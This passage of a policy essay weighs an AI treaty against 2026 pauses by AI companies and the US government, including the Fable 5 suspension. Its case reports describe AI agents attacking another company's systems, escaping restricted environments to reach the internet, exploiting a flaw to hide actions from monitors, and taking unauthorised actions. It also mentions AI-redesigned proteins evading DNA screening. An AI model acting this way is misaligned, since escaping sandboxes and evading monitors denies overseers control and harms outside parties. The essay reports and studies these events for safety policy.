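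The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices competent at virology over one summer. It can't rule out a smaller effect, because a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. It also didn't test trained biologists, who might gain more from the same advice, or the stronger models of 2026. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models now outperform experts with doctorates on written questions, experimental protocols and laboratory troubleshooting. But Hong and colleagues ran their trial because strong test results may not carry over to laboratory work.

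Claims about defence need the same caution, because a model that can answer questions about vaccines may not be able to help develop one. Some specialised tools have measured benefits. In 2023 Thadani and colleagues described EVEscape, a model trained only on data from before 2020. It predicted how the covid-19 virus would mutate about as accurately as large laboratory experiments, which could help vaccine designers prepare for new variants. In 2025 researchers led by Microsoft showed that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that the software screening DNA orders often missed them. They worked privately with suppliers on a fix, after which the software caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. They did this only on computers, without making the proteins, so it is uncertain how much protection the fix gives in practice.

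Designing vaccines faster would not necessarily make them available sooner. Moderna settled the design of its covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Testing and manufacturing took most of the year. As with software, the steps after discovery are the slow ones, so a limit on AI would lead to more deaths mainly if AI could shorten those steps too.

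Many biological defences do not need frontier AI. *AI Could Break Things* recommends better ventilation and air filtration, vaccines against whole families of viruses, wastewater monitoring, and spare factory capacity for tests and vaccines. These are risk-superior measures in Graham and Wiener's sense, because they would also reduce deaths from flu and covid. Governments could pay for them with or without an AI treaty. Supporters of a treaty should therefore explain why they are not also asking for these measures, and so should opponents who say that resilience makes a treaty unnecessary.

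### Which restrictions spare defenders

A compute threshold set for the largest general-purpose models would not cover tools like EVEscape, because specialised biological models have so far needed much less computing power. If the threshold fell over time to keep pace with better algorithms, it would start to cover them, and negotiators would need an exemption for medical and biological research. That exemption would be risky, because some of these models could also help an attacker.

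A ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models would hinder defenders more. With public weights, a hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' data to another company, and researchers can study the model in ways that a hosted service does not allow. Delaying publication by a year while giving safety researchers supervised access to the weights would preserve many of these benefits, and would probably give defenders more time than the present lag does.

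Requiring every model to refuse cyber or biological requests is the bluntest option, because it blocks defenders as well as attackers. Trusted access avoids this by checking who the user is. Anthropic's verification programme lets security professionals work without some of the usual safeguards, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes products that let defenders use a model's abilities without direct access to the model. These arrangements could continue under a treaty that limited public release, but they would not make up for a halt in training, which would leave trusted users with only the models that already existed.

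Trusted access tends to favour organisations that are already well defended. A large bank can pass a security check and has engineers to act on what the AI finds, while a school, a small clinic or a volunteer who maintains a program alone may be unable to do either. Anthropic is offering $35 million in credits to organisations that secure open-source software, but credits pay for more use of AI, and many maintainers lack time. Trusted users can also leak or misuse what they find, and the few who hold the strongest tools gain power over everyone else.

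States outside the agreement would receive some of the protection. A patch to widely used open-source software protects everyone who installs it, in any country. But outsiders could not use the restricted models to scan their own government systems or locally written software. If they also installed patches slowly, each published patch could show attackers a weakness that outsiders had not yet fixed. In Graham and Wiener's terms, this would be a risk transfer, because members would become safer partly at the expense of non-members.

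Excluded governments would also notice that members' security agencies might know for months about unrepaired flaws in software that everyone uses. They would have good reason to build their own models or support open ones, which would shorten the head start the agreement was meant to protect. Members could reduce this incentive by scanning outsiders' essential systems on request, through a service that kept the model's weights secure and reported flaws only to the system's owner. Few governments would let a rival search their power grid's software, so an independent body would probably have to run the service. Members might also prefer to keep such help as a reward for joining, which would leave hospitals in non-member countries without it.

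## What the pauses and limits of 2026 show

AI companies and the American government stopped or slowed work on frontier models several times in 2026. These episodes resemble an AI treaty more closely than reactor closures do, but there is no comparison case to show what would have happened at OpenAI or Anthropic without the pauses. Most of the information also comes from the companies themselves, which want to look careful.

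| Restraint | Who decided | Target risk | Duration | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of Claude Fable 5 (June) | US government | Misuse by people who bypass the safeguards | About 18 days | Access returned |
| Pause of some training (August) | OpenAI | AI agents attacking outside systems | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | OpenAI tightened its safeguards |
| Pause of riskier training (summer) | Anthropic | Unauthorised actions by AI agents | Several weeks | Most of the training resumed |
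| Pause of frontier training (September) | OpenAI | AI agents escaping from restricted systems | 11 days | OpenAI tested and repaired its defences |
| Delay of the next model (November) | Anthropic | Theft or misalignment of the new model | At least six weeks | Training due to begin in January |

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June as a public version of its Mythos 5 model, with added safeguards. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to the company's statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), the order was an export-control directive that cited national security without giving details. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Market Realist's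 *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* explains that the company switched off both models for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality.

Anthropic complied but objected. It had seen the technique used to find a few minor software flaws that were already known, and said other public models could find them too. It also doubted that any developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases. Sunstein's objection to strong precaution applies here, because a rule that bars any model whose safeguards can be bypassed would bar every model. But Anthropic had an interest in downplaying the danger, and the government had given it no written evidence that outsiders could check. It is therefore unclear whether the order was a false positive.

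Anthropic named a countervailing risk to defenders, who use this kind of capability every day to find and fix flaws. Defenders probably lost little over the 18 days, since Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed available.

The order may have had a more lasting effect abroad. According to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, responded by raising technological sovereignty and pointing to his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips. If allies react to sudden cut-offs by building their own frontier models, a later treaty will have to cover more developers. One minister's remarks are only slight evidence that this will happen.

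Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe models. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, it asked for a fair and transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts, and said this order had not followed one. Officials can most easily abuse a power to pause AI when they do not have to say what would satisfy them.

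### Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the company's August pause. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems in July, and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. For two weeks, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued (Fortune, 2026).

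OpenAI says its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of the delayed work was probably safety research, because the company says it was moving safety and alignment projects to the secured systems first. A pause that interrupts safety research creates what Graham and Wiener call a risk offset, and resuming that research first is a sensible way to reduce it.

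The August pause did not prevent another failure. On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, this time for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The failure suggests that OpenAI ended the August pause too early, although its repairs may have prevented other escapes.

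During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted systems. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company fixed the weaknesses they used and resumed training on 1 October. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but this wording does not rule out harder routes.

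During a pilot review earlier in the year, two outside safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

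The September pause also had a side benefit. The agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that popular web software relies on. Its developers had corrected the underlying error in February without realising it was a security problem, but they released a new version only after OpenAI told them about the flaw. Rascoff and Revesz would want this benefit counted along with the delay to research. A complete halt would not have produced it, because it depended on OpenAI continuing to run its agents in tests.

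Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October but did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, so they lost only the newer version's improvements. Shelving a release protects the public from misuse of the model, but if the developer keeps using the model internally, a few people gain exclusive access to it, which Davidson and colleagues count as a risk factor for a coup.

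In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unauthorised actions in three incidents. It then stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests of them. It also suspended higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, and most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Stopping evaluations protects outsiders from a test that goes wrong, but the developer learns less about how dangerous its model is. A long halt to evaluations could therefore increase the risk it was meant to reduce, unless the developer also stopped training and releasing models.

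Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. This is a small example of a limit whose end depends on evidence instead of a fixed date, although Anthropic both wrote the criteria and judged whether its teams had met them.

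### How much time Anthropic's later steps would gain

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It may extend the delay, which was not a response to an incident. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), on the website Freedom Bunker, reports that Anthropic also suspended general releases of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse.

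Anthropic also adopted a waiting period, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes as a way to slow recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

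These steps would delay dangerous AI by much less than their stated lengths of six weeks or 90 days, because research continues in the meantime. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, modelled the effects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He estimates that the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid AI progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges.

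Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the 14-day wait is absurdly short. He compares the AI race to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 km/h, and says Anthropic is offering to slow to 85 when it ought to stop the car. He supposes there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerous AI. Six waits would total 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter if researchers kept using the previous model during each wait.

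Amodei's steps fall short of his own standard. In September he wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. By Lifland's estimates, the 14-day wait gains at most a month, and the wait Amodei wants Congress to require gains less than six months unless the agency extends it.

The harm from these delays is also small. Suppose that AI would otherwise have prevented every death from the day it arrived. At 170,000 deaths a day, a four-week delay would then lead to about 4.8 million deaths. It would save as many people now alive, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by only about 0.06 percentage points. A five-month delay would need to lower it by about 0.3 points. Bostrom's worry about deaths during a pause is therefore a weak objection to these measures, unless they do almost nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

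### Would a pause hand the lead to rivals?

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development when safety lagged behind capability, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026). Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In June Anthropic said a worldwide slowdown would probably be good, but that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development*. The rivals' progress would then offset the safety benefit of the pause, more so if they were less careful.

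A few months later, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work without any binding agreement. This was possible partly because the pauses were short and left most of their research running. The fear of rivals may therefore limit how long a company pauses alone, rather than prevent it from pausing. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the top American companies are usually within a few months of each other, and Chinese models usually trail them by no more than six to 12 months.

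Competitors did carry on. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. But Anthropic announced its November delay after all four had come out, so that delay can't have caused their release. Showing that a pause moved development to rivals would require evidence that Google trained more models, or trained them sooner, because its competitors had slowed down. Rivals that keep to their existing plans still gain ground on the company that pauses, but they don't add to the total danger in the same way as rivals that respond by training more models or training them sooner.

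Employees of the leading AI companies tried to change this calculation with an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours, and Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited it with the summer pauses. The letter may have made it easier for each company to slow down by showing that the other was willing to. But both companies attributed their pauses mainly to incidents with their own models, and OpenAI had restricted its research systems immediately after the July attack.

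On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) turned the idea into a plan. It proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, and that their governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluator proposal. In the case reports above, companies judged their own repairs. Outside evaluators could address this weakness if they are free to publish what they find.

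He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Today's models can deceive and hack, so researchers can study those behaviours directly. This agrees with Bostrom's view that the best pause comes late, and with the point that waiting is valuable only if people learn something. Pausing late also means accepting the danger of having such models in the laboratory, which led to the incidents of 2026.

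Limits on speed also face a legal obstacle, because competitors who agree to slow down could violate antitrust law. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. The exemptions would need limits because companies could use a safety agreement to keep prices high or shut out newcomers.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He would let the United States slow down only as far as its lead allows. To protect that lead, he supports measures including restrictions on advanced chips for China and better protection against model theft (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

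In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. Amodei doesn't explain how a small advantage in AI models would become military dominance when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. Bauschard also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those things irrelevant. This is a fair challenge, because a company that wants to keep building powerful AI has an interest in exaggerating what would happen if a rival built it first, but it does not show that a Chinese lead would be harmless.

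Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the rivalry. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so only an international agreement can provide enough time. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed, going as slowly as it could without losing its lead. The United States could reverse this bargaining move, but it could not recover the lost time if China kept working. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and notes that there are other ways to slow China down.

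Other critics worry about the people who would enforce the limits. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complained that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not the officials who could switch it off, and that the largest companies would end up writing the rules. Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland replies that disputed judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is immature, but he still prefers government decisions to letting companies judge themselves. The Fable 5 order suggests that Le Pogam's worry is realistic, although it also shows that officials can already act arbitrarily without the law Amodei proposes.

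### Voluntary promises and a postponed law

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's September proposal, but the American and Chinese governments were much less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Each government suspected that restraint would benefit the other, which is one way a campaign for limits can intensify rivalry even if no limits are adopted.

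Trump nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology companies on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators, so it may improve the evidence about what companies do. But a company that found its promises too burdensome could abandon them, as Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause.

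Days earlier, the United States and China had agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a series of talks, with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported. The United States calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China calls them an AI dialogue in its statement. An incident channel is a modest precaution that could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack. It gives neither government power over the other's laboratories, so it avoids most of the dangers of an inspectorate, but it is also little evidence that either would admit inspectors.

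The European Union has binding rules, and in 2026 it loosened some of them before they applied. Its AI Act would have imposed duties on many "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July moved those duties to December 2027. It also moved the duties for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, as the National Law Review reported. The same law tightened the rules elsewhere by banning AI-generated intimate imagery.

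The postponement is evidence against the view that governments only extend restrictions on AI. However, officials lifting a ban on superintelligence would have to fear blame for a global catastrophe, which the officials who postponed duties on recruitment software did not. The EU also changed the rules before companies had reorganised around them or a large agency had come to depend on them. An international halt would test whether fear of blame and reliance on the rules make restrictions hard to lift, and whether inspectors could find a hidden training run, but no group of states has adopted one yet.
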